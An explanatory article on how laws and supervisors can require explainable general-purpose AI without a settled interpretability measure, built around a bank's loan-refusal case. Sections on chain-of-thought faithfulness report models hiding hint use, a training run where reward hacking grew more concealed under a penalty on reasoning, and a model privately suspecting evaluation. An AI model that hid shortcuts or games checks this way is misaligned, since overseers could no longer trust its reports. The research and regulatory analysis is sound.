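# Transparency requirements for general-purpose AI models without a settled measure of interpretability

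## What a rule asks for when it asks for an explainable model

Transparency requirements for artificial intelligence oblige an organisation to disclose facts about an AI model or to make the model's behaviour understandable to someone. They appear in laws, technical standards, supervisory guidance and contracts. Many were written for models that did one job, such as scoring borrowers, but they now also apply to general-purpose models. These models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their own products. There is no accepted way to measure how explainable a general-purpose model is, so legislators, supervisors and buyers have to decide what to require in the meantime.

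Suppose a bank rents a large language model from a supplier and uses it to process loan applications. The model reads each applicant's form, payslips and bank statements, writes a summary and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer makes the final decision. The officer follows the model's recommendation to refuse one applicant, and four people want an explanation.

The applicant wants to know what to dispute or what to change. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, gives an example of an explanation that would help: the mortgage would have been approved if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. The loan officer has a few minutes per file and wants to know whether to trust this recommendation or whether the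 model misread a payslip. The bank's validator, who tests models independently of the team that built them, cares much less about one file than about how the system behaves over thousands of applications, including unusual ones. The supervisor, the public authority that oversees the bank, wants to know whether the bank understands its model well enough to answer for it, and whether the refusals amount to unlawful discrimination.

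*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls the reasons for a single decision "local" and the general patterns in a model's behaviour "global". The applicant and the officer mostly want local reasons, while the validator and the supervisor mostly want global patterns. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suspect that needs vary with the reader's expertise and available time, which differ between the officer and the validator. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023), a review of EU, US and UK policy documents, reports a similar split from research on how people use explanations: someone subject to a decision needs grounds to contest it, while an auditor needs to judge whether the system is fit to deploy. A chart of statistical weights might satisfy the validator but be useless to the applicant. A rule that requires an "explainable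 model" without naming an audience therefore leaves much of the requirement unstated.

### Three words and their rival definitions

Transparency, the broadest of the three terms in common use, is the duty to disclose facts about a model and how it is made, tested and used. A bank can meet much of this duty for a model that nobody understands. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, gives the extreme case of disclosing a language model's billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their values specify the model completely, but reading them would teach a person almost nothing about it.

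Following Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, explainability is how far someone can explain to a person why a model produced its output, and interpretability is how far a person can understand the inner workings that produced it. Interpretability is harder to achieve under these definitions. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is simple enough to read directly, and anyone who can read it can also explain what it did. But a model can be explainable without being interpretable. If a model is too complex to read, a bank can still compute a post-hoc explanation without following the model's computation, for instance by altering the inputs slightly and observing how the output changes.

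The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the two words the other way round. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, explainability answers "how" the system made a decision, interpretability answers "why", and transparency answers "what happened". NIST is revising the framework. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the reversal in a footnote, but the distinction is slight even in their own examples. One of their "how" questions is how a model determined that a property should not be insured, which most people would hear as a "why" question.

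Other bodies define explainability differently. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, US financial regulators define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which is close to what the FSI paper calls interpretability. The OECD's definition focuses on the people an outcome affects, and the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's on how far someone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project that wrote guidelines on data ethics, includes the human decisions around a system, such as where to apply it, so the bank would also have to explain why it used a language model in lending at all. In their technical specification TS 6254, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) concede "a certain terminological inconsistency" and use "explainability" as an umbrella term. Researchers are also inconsistent. Doshi-Velez and Kim merge the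 two terms by defining interpretability as the ability to explain, and the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) criticises papers that have "explainability" in the title but are really about interpretability, and vice versa.

The difference between these definitions matters because the words carry legal duties. Suppose a rule said only that "the model shall be interpretable", and it applied to the loan. In the FSI sense, somebody must be able to understand the model's inner workings, so the bank probably could not use a large language model at all. In NIST's sense, the bank could often meet the requirement by describing why the system made a particular recommendation. Using "explainable" instead would not help much, since the FSI sense would then require reasons and NIST's would require an account of mechanisms. NIST's requirement is looser than it first sounds, however, because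 it accepts a description of how the system functions, adapted to the reader's role.

*Article 13* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text current to 27 July 2026, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to make them "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". It later calls for information that is relevant to "explain" the output. The Act's list of definitions doesn't include transparency, interpretation or explanation. A non-binding recital describes transparency partly in terms of explainability, which is also undefined, and *Recital 72* refers to enabling deployers to understand how the system works, which is a wider aim than interpreting its output. CERRE finds two possible duties here, a broad one to convey how the system works in general and a narrow one to convey why it produced a particular output. For the loan officer, the first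 would mean a manual and the second a note on every file. Lenders have some time to find out which duty applies, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July so that *Article 13* applies only from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing a person's creditworthiness.

Leaving such words open lets courts and standards bodies fill in the detail later. This is useful because the right explanation depends on the use, and a single meaning fixed for loans, hiring and medicine would suit at most one of them. But in Europe the process has been slow. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Nannini, in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, traces the dispute that followed between scholars who read the phrase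 as a right to an explanation and those who read it as a much narrower right to learn that an automated system exists and roughly what it does. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice was still settling what counts as a "decision". It held that a credit score is one when a lender draws strongly on it, which might well cover the recommendation in the loan case even though an officer signs the refusal. Until the meaning is settled, the organisation that writes the explanation chooses it, and Nannini, Balayn and Smith warn that this discretion invites "ethics-washing", the claim to honour a principle without doing what it requires.

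### Why a general-purpose model is harder to explain than a scorecard

A credit scorecard is a table of points. An applicant gains points for years in the same job and loses points for each missed payment, and the bank compares the total with a cut-off. The applicant could redo the sum by hand, and the reasons for a refusal are the lines where they lost or failed to gain points. All four people in the loan case can use the same table, though the supervisor may still ask why the points were set that way.

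The first obstacle to explaining a large language model is its size. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can follow about seven rules at once. GPT-3, a 2020 language model that is small by current standards, has 175 billion parameters. No single parameter stands for a recognizable fact such as a missed payment. The parameters interact, and nobody can conclusively attribute an output to particular combinations of inputs.

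Chance also affects the answer, because a language model repeatedly picks the next word, or piece of a word, at random from the most likely candidates. The same application can therefore produce a different answer on a second run, and a recommendation to refuse may reflect both the applicant's debts and the random selection. A bank can reduce this variation if the supplier offers a setting for it, but that does not make the model easier to interpret.

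The model's open-endedness affects the validator more than the applicant. A scorecard does one thing, and the bank can check its predictions against who repaid. The language model also summarises documents, and staff may later use it to draft letters to customers in arrears. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Singapore's financial regulator has noticed that banks struggle to find a ready "ground truth", a set of known right answers to test against, for some of these newer uses. For example, it is hard to say what the one correct summary of somebody's bank statements would be.

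Last, the bank did not make the model. The AI Act separates the provider, which supplies an AI system or model, from the deployer, which uses it. Under *Article 3*, an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider, so the bank in the loan case is probably both provider and deployer of the lending system, and the model's maker is its supplier. Article 13 requires providers to inform deployers, which here mostly means that one part of the bank must inform another, while the supplier has the facts that the validator lacks. The Act places separate duties on makers of general-purpose models, and CERRE notes that it also requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree by contract what information and technical access the supplier will give. Suppliers may be reluctant, for commercial reasons, to say how a model works or how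 they trained it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the responding firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

### Rules about process and rules about outcome

A process-based requirement tells an organisation what to do, record or disclose. For the lender it might read:

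> Before using a model in lending decisions, and each time the model version changes, the lender must record the version, its instructions to the model, the tests it ran and their results, and the name of the person who approved the use.

An outcome-based requirement sets a result and leaves the route to the organisation:

> When the lender refuses an application, it shall tell the applicant which facts would have to be different. If those facts change and nothing else does, the system shall recommend approval in at least 95 of 100 repeat runs.

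An inspector can check the first clause by asking for the file, but the lender can comply with it even if nobody at the bank knows why the model rejects applicants. The second clause is closer to what the applicant wants, but it depends on a good test.

Real provisions often require both an outcome and specific disclosures. In the European Commission's text, the first paragraph of Article 13 sets the outcome that deployers must be able to interpret the system's output. The third paragraph lists what the instructions for use must contain, including the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. The article gives no measure for the outcome, and CERRE calls the level of detail it implies "a highly abstract benchmark". Compliance with the list is much easier to prove, so providers will probably concentrate on that.

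### What a measure must do before a law can rest a pass mark on it

The 95 in the sample clause is invented, and the clause mainly shows what could go wrong with such a number.

The measure has to track the property it is named for. Suppose the model marked the applicant down for living in a poor district, and the bank writes that £10,000 more in income would have changed the result. That may be true in 100 runs out of 100, so the explanation passes even though it leaves out the effect of the district. The clause doesn't test for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually caused the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly say that convenient stand-ins for interpretability, such as how few inputs a model uses, are most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them. NIST uses a borrowed definition of validation that requires objective evidence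 for "a specific intended use". The intended use matters here because a measure that predicts how well validators understand a model may not predict how well applicants understand it.

The measure also has to be repeatable. Two inspectors who test the same system in the same month should get nearly the same figure, or the bank will appeal and win. Running each case 100 times accounts for random variation in the model's outputs, but the supplier may still update the model between the two visits, so the rule would have to fix the version as well as the method.

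A measure of explainability used in law has to resist gaming, a condition that a laboratory can ignore. A bank under the sample clause could tell every refused applicant to triple their income and clear all their debts. The system would then recommend approval nearly every time, so the bank would get a perfect score even though its letter was useless to applicants. A drafter could cap the size of the change, but the bank's lawyers would look for another gap. Explanations of complex models can also be manipulated in subtler ways, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note in their list of the known weaknesses of current techniques.

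Finally, the measure has to support a threshold. Someone must be able to say why 95 is enough and 90 is not, preferably by pointing to something that goes wrong for applicants when the score is below the threshold. A legal pass mark needs a validated metric, meaning a measure that meets all of these conditions. For explainability, the threshold may be the hardest part. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that explainability is not binary, and that an assessor could conclude "yes, to a certain extent", with the point of acceptance depending on the context and on who is asking. A supervisor who talks to the same bank every year can work with an answer like that, but a court deciding whether to uphold a fine would struggle. NIST leaves the choice of both metrics and thresholds to human judgement. Writing about accuracy, CERRE observes that some medical systems can be tested against a measurable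 outcome, such as whether a drug led to better health, whereas in hiring it is unclear even on what basis to call a choice good. It recommends developing separate performance measures for each high-risk field, so that the number in a lending rule could at least come from evidence about loans.

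## Why no measure of interpretability has been accepted

Researchers have proposed many measures that might supply the number in a lending rule. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, sort the measures for post-hoc explanations into six families. Faithfulness and robustness matter most for the loan case. An explanation is robust if it stays much the same when conditions change slightly. Explanations have no ground truth, which is a problem for all six families. A large language model has no table of points to check an explanation against, so researchers measure properties that a good explanation ought to have.

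### Deletion tests

A deletion test is a fairly direct measure of an explanation's faithfulness. The tester removes the factor that the explanation names, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. If the factor really drove the decision, removing it should change the decision, so a large change is evidence for the explanation.

Suppose the applicant has debts of £18,000, started the current job eight months ago and lives in a poor district. All the numbers in this example are invented. The model's answers vary, so the bank runs the application 100 times, and the model recommends refusal 90 times. The validator then removes one factor at a time and runs the application another 100 times. The two obvious ways to remove a factor are to replace it with the average for all the bank's applicants or to leave the entry blank.

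| Factor removed | Refusals with the average put in | Drop from 90 | Refusals with the entry left blank | Drop from 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 20 | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| Time in job | 25 | 65 | 85 | 5 |
| District | 80 | 10 | 35 | 55 |

Suppose the bank has drafted two letters to the applicant, one attributing the refusal to the debts and the other to the new job. When average values are substituted, the letters score 70 and 65, a gap smaller than the variation expected by chance in samples of 100. Both letters would pass any plausible threshold despite giving different reasons. The model mostly refuses people who have both high debts and a new job, so removing either one usually produces an approval. The three drops also add up to 145, more than the 90 refusals to be explained, so they cannot represent each factor's share of the refusals.

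A model that refuses applicants for either high debts or a new job is a bigger problem for this kind of score. If an applicant has both, the model still refuses when one is removed. A letter naming either one would therefore score close to zero, even though the reason it names is sufficient for a refusal.

With the entries left blank, the district scores highest. The bank's typical applicant lives in a similarly poor district, so substituting the average changes little, whereas a blank removes the district entirely. Debts and time in job score lower with blanks because the model counts missing evidence against the applicant. Neither baseline is wrong, since averages show how this applicant differs from others and blanks show what the model does without the information. But a bank that wanted to keep the district out of its letters would choose the average. Seth and Sankarapu cite several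 studies in which faithfulness scores changed with the baseline and the order of removal.

When a tester removes several factors in turn, the effect attributed to each depends on the order. Suppose that removing both debts and time in job cuts refusals from 90 to 15. If debts go first, they account for a drop of 70 and time in job for 5. If time in job goes first, it accounts for 65 and debts for 10. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, averages over the possible orders. Debts get (70 + 10) / 2 = 40 and time in job gets (65 + 5) / 2 = 35, which add up to the full drop of 75. Averaging removes the dependence on order, but the figures still depend on taking "removed" to mean "replaced by the average".

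Testing the effect of an applicant's debts is harder in practice with a language model than with a scorecard. A scorecard has one box for debts, but a language model's input includes them on the form, in the bank statements and perhaps in a payslip deduction. The tester has to edit all of these consistently and can easily produce a file that no real applicant would send. The model's output may then change more because the file is odd than because the debts are missing.

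### Stability under small input changes

A second candidate measure compares the explanations for two nearly identical applications. If an applicant with £100 more income gets a completely different explanation, something is probably wrong with the explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned this into a number by borrowing a notion from calculus called local Lipschitz continuity. For an explanation method *f* and an application *x*, the measure is

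$$L(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

where *x'* ranges over the applications close to *x*. The top of the fraction is how much the explanation changes and the bottom is how much the application changes, so a high value means an unstable explanation.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested SHAP and another popular method, LIME, on a small artificial dataset. Both gave stable explanations for a linear model, but for a neural network with just two layers, the explanations varied significantly between similar inputs. LIME generates variations on an input, runs the model on each and fits a simple, readable model to the outputs. Because it generates new variations each time, two inspectors could run it on the same file and model and get different reasons. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes LIME as unstable by design for this reason.

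However, stability is a poor guide to accuracy. A bank that blames debts in every letter gives perfectly stable explanations, whether or not debts were the reason. Near a cut-off, the model may also switch from one consideration to another, and a faithful explanation should then switch too. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) gives some evidence that a less stable method can be more accurate. The experiments used logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough for researchers to work out the right explanation and compare. LIME was the least stable of the three methods tested and also the most accurate. A legal threshold for stability could therefore have excluded the best method, at least on those models. The stability measures also ranked the methods differently. SHAP came first on the Lipschitz measure, while a third method, LPI, came first on two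 measures based on the five most important factors.

There is also no obvious pass mark. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that a reasonable value depends on the application, and they use their numbers only to compare methods.

### Agreement between methods, and explainers with an interest

Without a ground truth, a validator might run several explanation methods and check whether they agree, for example by counting how many of their top five factors match. Agreement doesn't establish that the methods are right, because two methods that share a baseline can make the same mistake. Methods also often disagree, and the measure doesn't show which one is right.

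In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person, using a standard income dataset with 12 inputs. A version of SHAP attributed a large part of the prediction to the first input, while DiCE, which searches for small changes that would reverse the decision, ranked the ninth input highest. The model was a gradient-boosted tree, which is far simpler than a language model.

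Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as an engineer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, in which the person who gives the explanation and the person who receives it have opposing interests. Their standard adversarial example is a loan refusal. The applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank, so the bank would like to give an explanation that is hard to challenge.

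According to this argument, legally required explanations are meant to let people trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and they can do this only if they are true. But a complicated model generally has no unique "true internal reason" for a decision, because there is no mathematically unique way to divide the decision among the inputs. Someone therefore has to choose how to divide it. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings and, for some methods, the reference data that represent a typical applicant. It also trained the model, so it can influence the exact shape of the boundary between approvals and refusals. This lets the bank find an explanation that suits it without falsifying anything, and the applicant cannot show that the explanation is wrong.

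Bordt and colleagues think that testing the explanations doesn't help much. An examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to do more could test the decisions directly and would hardly need the explanations. The researchers conclude that a legislator unwilling to give the bank any discretion has to forbid black-box models for that use.

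A regulator could instead make these choices itself, prescribing SHAP, its settings and a public reference dataset, which would take away most of the bank's freedom. Results would then be comparable between banks, which seems worth having where a rule already relies on such explanations. But prescribing a method would not make it the right one, and the bank would still control the shape of the boundary. The argument is also limited in scope. Bordt and colleagues considered models that take a table of inputs, and they accept that post-hoc explanations are useful in cooperative settings. The bank's validator arguably works in such a setting, since the validator wants to find faults before the supervisor does.

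Later work has mostly extended this concern. Seth and Sankarapu describe how a developer can manipulate metrics as well as explanations, by adjusting a test's parameters until the preferred method scores best or by tuning explanations to score well without reflecting how the model decides. They are more hopeful than Bordt and colleagues and call for research into tamper-resistant metrics for each field. Their position paper sets out requirements for such metrics but does not supply one.

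### Whether people can predict the model

Another option is to test how well people can predict a model's output after reading its explanations. For example, an experimenter shows loan officers some applications with the model's recommendations and explanations, then gives them new applications and counts how often they predict the recommendation correctly. The score is their improvement over officers who saw no explanations. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) separates claims of this sort, which need user studies, from formal properties of a model, which an analyst can check without involving users.

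This measure is closer to what most people mean by understanding, but a high score can be misleading. If the model refuses 90% of applicants, an officer who always predicts refusal is right 90% of the time. An officer can also predict well from a false belief. Suppose the model penalizes applicants from poor districts, where people tend to have high debts. An officer who thinks the model penalizes debt will usually predict its decisions correctly, but will be wrong about why it refuses people, which is what a discrimination lawyer would need to know.

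The result also applies only to readers like those in the study. With a general-purpose model, it is unclear what readers should have to predict. Nobody could predict a summary of someone's bank statements word for word, and under a looser standard someone has to judge which predictions are close enough. Each new model version would in principle need another study. Whether explanations help people make better decisions is a separate question.

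### Benchmarks for methods that read a model's internals

The measures so far probe the model from outside. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to understand the computation itself by studying activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of "features". Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a missed payment.

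Researchers can score a sparse autoencoder on how accurately it rebuilds the original activations and how few features it needs, but a good score doesn't establish that the model itself uses those features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that without a ground truth, researchers can't tell genuine features from artefacts of the rebuilding. The paper's remedy is a language model built to keep a fixed number of neurons active at each step, so that researchers know which units the tools should find. Like testing LIME on logistic regression, this can cast doubt on a tool that fails, but a tool that passes may still fail on a commercial model that wasn't designed to be interpretable.

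Other work casts doubt on the existing benchmarks. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden redundancy among features and hidden polysemanticity, where a single feature responds to several unrelated things. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites earlier findings that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. This is a serious defect for a regulator, because two inspectors could follow the same procedure and get different sets of features.

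Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out three standards in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, published in May, that interpretability would need to meet before it could serve as a form of testing. A claim about a model's workings should be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism turns up across runs and under small disturbances; and predictive, meaning that it identifies failures before they happen. In their view, many current claims about models' internals fall short. Altering one feature often affects several behaviours, the same alteration doesn't reliably have the same effect on similar inputs, and several features can each appear to drive one behaviour, with no principled way to tell which one does. This position paper assesses other people's results and reports no experiment of its own.

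Those results are mixed. In one medical study, a model had to reason through concepts that doctors had defined, and it read knee X-rays significantly better when experts corrected the concepts. But experts had to label the concepts in advance, which is hard to do for a model with no fixed task. In another case, researchers used chat-formatted text to find a feature that seemed to control whether a chat model refuses requests, but the feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

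Lee and colleagues also describe a hypothetical neuron in a translation model that activates whenever the text mentions a male doctor. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, nobody can say whether the neuron represents "doctor" or "male", and only one reading implies bias. A validator would face the same problem with a feature that was active for applicants from poor districts who also had irregular incomes. Bordt and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in post-hoc explanations, but this one arises even when everyone is honest and has full access to the model.

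*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from November, proposes a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims about a model's internals. It still lists evaluation as an open problem because the field lacks accepted benchmark standards.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is less cautious. The informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled neurons and can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture. If this holds up, some of the trouble with sparse autoencoders may come from using a second model at all. But "easy to interpret" is itself a judgement that needs a validated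 test, and the bank would still need more than an account of each neuron to explain a particular refusal.

### Whether written reasoning reports what drove the answer

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. The loan officer could read an explanation that the model identified the debts, compared them with income and recommended refusal, but this text may not describe what actually produced the recommendation.

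In the usual test, researchers ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch. The score is the share of switched answers whose written reasoning mentions the hint. A validator could run a version of this test on the loan system by adding a note that the branch manager expects a refusal.

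In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), when models used a hint to answer a question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) places this result in a line of research going back to 2023, which found that written reasoning is often a rationalisation after the fact.

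The hint test comes closer to a ground truth than the other measures here, since the researchers planted the cause themselves. But it covers only planted hints, so a model might mention every one and still not mention the influence of an applicant's district. The score also depends on details of the set-up, as the title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) indicates. That paper also cites an objection to the whole approach, which is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A person who says "the debts are too high" after a nudge from the manager may be leaving out the nudge without misreporting the rest.

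Researchers haven't settled on a replacement. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* describes FaithCoT-Bench, a 2026 benchmark for judging individual pieces of reasoning instead of averages, which is closer to what an applicant would need. In autumn 2026, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* proposed a test based on intervention, *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* used the model's internal computation as the point of comparison, and *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* scored faithfulness alongside efficiency. These are different quantities, and a model could do well on one and badly on another.

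An accident at Google shows what may happen when training penalizes a model's written reasoning. Google described it in October 2026 in Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and in the model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly) also fell on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the model did not take fewer shortcuts. According to the passage of the report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the real number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

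This was a small run that Google did not use for any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over. The cause is fairly clear, though, because the wording stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Similarly, if a legal rule failed any lending model whose reasoning mentioned an applicant's district, suppliers would have a reason to train out such mentions. This run suggests that the model might still use the district without mentioning it.

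Even without such pressure, written reasoning may be becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), a post about Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The post also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

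The team responds by looking inside the model, but with a more modest aim than before. For years it had tried to break models down into interpretable parts and explain fully how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey writes that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now favours safety work likely to produce useful results within about 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier.

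Translating internal activity into ordinary language has been more successful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained two language models together. One describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The more closely the reconstruction matches the original, the more information the description must contain. When the researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. They corroborated their audit findings with independent methods.

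The training, however, rewards accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly reward faithful or readable descriptions. A description could in principle help the second model for reasons that a human reader would miss. Still, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions grew more informative over training in all three models they tried. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but according to Lindsey's update, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A bank's validator could reasonably use such a tool as a source of leads. A regulator would need to know how often it misses a particular fault, such as a model's reliance on an applicant's district, before basing a pass mark on it.

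## The case for requiring records and risk management

A regulator that cannot measure how well people understand a model can still require the company that makes it to look for ways the model might fail, write down what it finds, act on the findings and show the records to an inspector. Legal scholars call this management-based regulation, a well-studied kind of process-based requirement. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sets out when it is likely to succeed. The paper covers food plants, chemical works and factory pollution, where regulators also struggled to measure what they wanted to control.

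### Regulating the planning instead of the result

A rule can apply to a firm's planning, its actions or the results that affect other people. Coglianese and Lazer call a rule technology-based if it prescribes an action, such as fitting a particular filter, and performance-based if it requires a result, such as keeping workers' exposure to a chemical below a limit. A management-based rule applies to planning and requires the firm to identify the hazards in its own operations, choose its own controls, monitor them and correct them when they fail.

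If the regulator can measure results cheaply, Coglianese and Lazer generally favor having it set the required result and letting each firm find the cheapest way to achieve it. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, the regulator can work out a good method and prescribe it to everyone. Management-based rules are for cases where results are expensive to measure and firms differ or their technology is changing. The firms then know far more than the regulator about what could go wrong, and the rule requires them to use that knowledge.

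Meat inspection is their clearest example. Inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't detect bacteria. A laboratory test does, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back. Plants also vary too much for the department to prescribe one method for all of them. In 1996 it therefore adopted Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant lists the hazards at every stage of processing, identifies the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point and records whether it stayed within the limit. Inspectors can read the plan and the records.

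General-purpose models seem to fit the theory on both counts. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply it to AI and argue that these models have too many uses, and change too quickly, for a regulator to fix one design or one test in advance. They give the example of a ban on using race as an input, which can misfire because a model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban may stop developers from checking whether it does. They would instead require each firm to document its system's purpose and identify how it could fail and whom it could harm. They might also require red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave.

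Coglianese and Crum illustrate the benefit of process rules with a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road at night. The car's AI had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but had not determined whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. This is speculation about one accident, but it explains much of the appeal of process rules, because a reviewer could have noticed the gap in the testing without understanding the car's neural network.

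Coglianese and Crum's argument is stronger for the supplier, whose model has thousands of uses, than for the bank, whose loan system has one. They accept that narrow, well-defined uses, such as an AI-assisted braking system, can face ordinary performance tests. A supervisor may not be able to measure how well the bank understands the model, but it can count loan refusals by district or compare them with later defaults.

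### Making a firm look for problems it would rather not find

Companies already have some reason to manage their risks, since a food company that poisons its customers will soon go out of business. Coglianese and Lazer ask what a law has to add. In their model, a firm first decides whether to plan, which costs $C_p$. It learns $M$, its own net gain or loss from carrying out the plan, only after planning, so beforehand it knows only the expected value, $E(M)$. The expected penalty is $P_1$ for not planning and $P_2$ for planning but not carrying out the plan.

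If planning looks worthwhile ($E(M) - C_p$ is positive) and its results would pay for themselves ($M$ is positive), the firm will plan and act without any law. If planning looks like a waste of money but its results would pay for themselves, the law only has to compel the planning. Massachusetts relied on this when it required factories to plan reductions in their use of toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of the factories reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. If planning looks worthwhile but the results turn out to be costly, the law has to compel action. Often neither is worthwhile for the firm and the law has to compel both, which Coglianese and Lazer think is probably the most common case.

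A law that requires firms to fix hazards but not to look for them can discourage them from looking. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million. The expected benefit of planning before its cost, $E(M)$, is then $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a hazard that the regulator will force the firm to fix for $2 million, $E(M)$ falls to 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000, and the firm is better off not planning.

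A model's supplier faces a similar choice when deciding whether to study how its model treats applicants from poor districts. If the law only requires it to correct the faults it knows about, it saves money by not looking for others. Suppose the study costs $50,000 and the other figures are the same. The supplier will do the study only if the expected penalty for skipping it, $P_1$, is more than $150,000. This is a central reason why supporters of process rules want to require the study itself and a record of it. But $P_1$ is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so the requirement's effect also depends on having enough inspectors.

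### What happened in food and chemicals

The early results of HACCP were encouraging. Coglianese and Lazer report that Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product, and that the combined incidence of seven bacterial food-borne illnesses fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. They acknowledge that these are before-and-after comparisons without a control group. The meat programme also included performance standards for Salmonella and E. coli, so some of the improvement may have come from those standards rather than from planning. Toxic emissions in Massachusetts, which had a planning law, fell by 87% during the 1990s, but many neighbouring states without one also did better than the national average. Coglianese and Crum cite two later studies that support the approach. One found less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws, and the other found fewer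 food-borne illnesses after HACCP rules were introduced.

Compliance was much worse than one might infer from these results. When the USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors once a year. On about half of its visits, the chosen production line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

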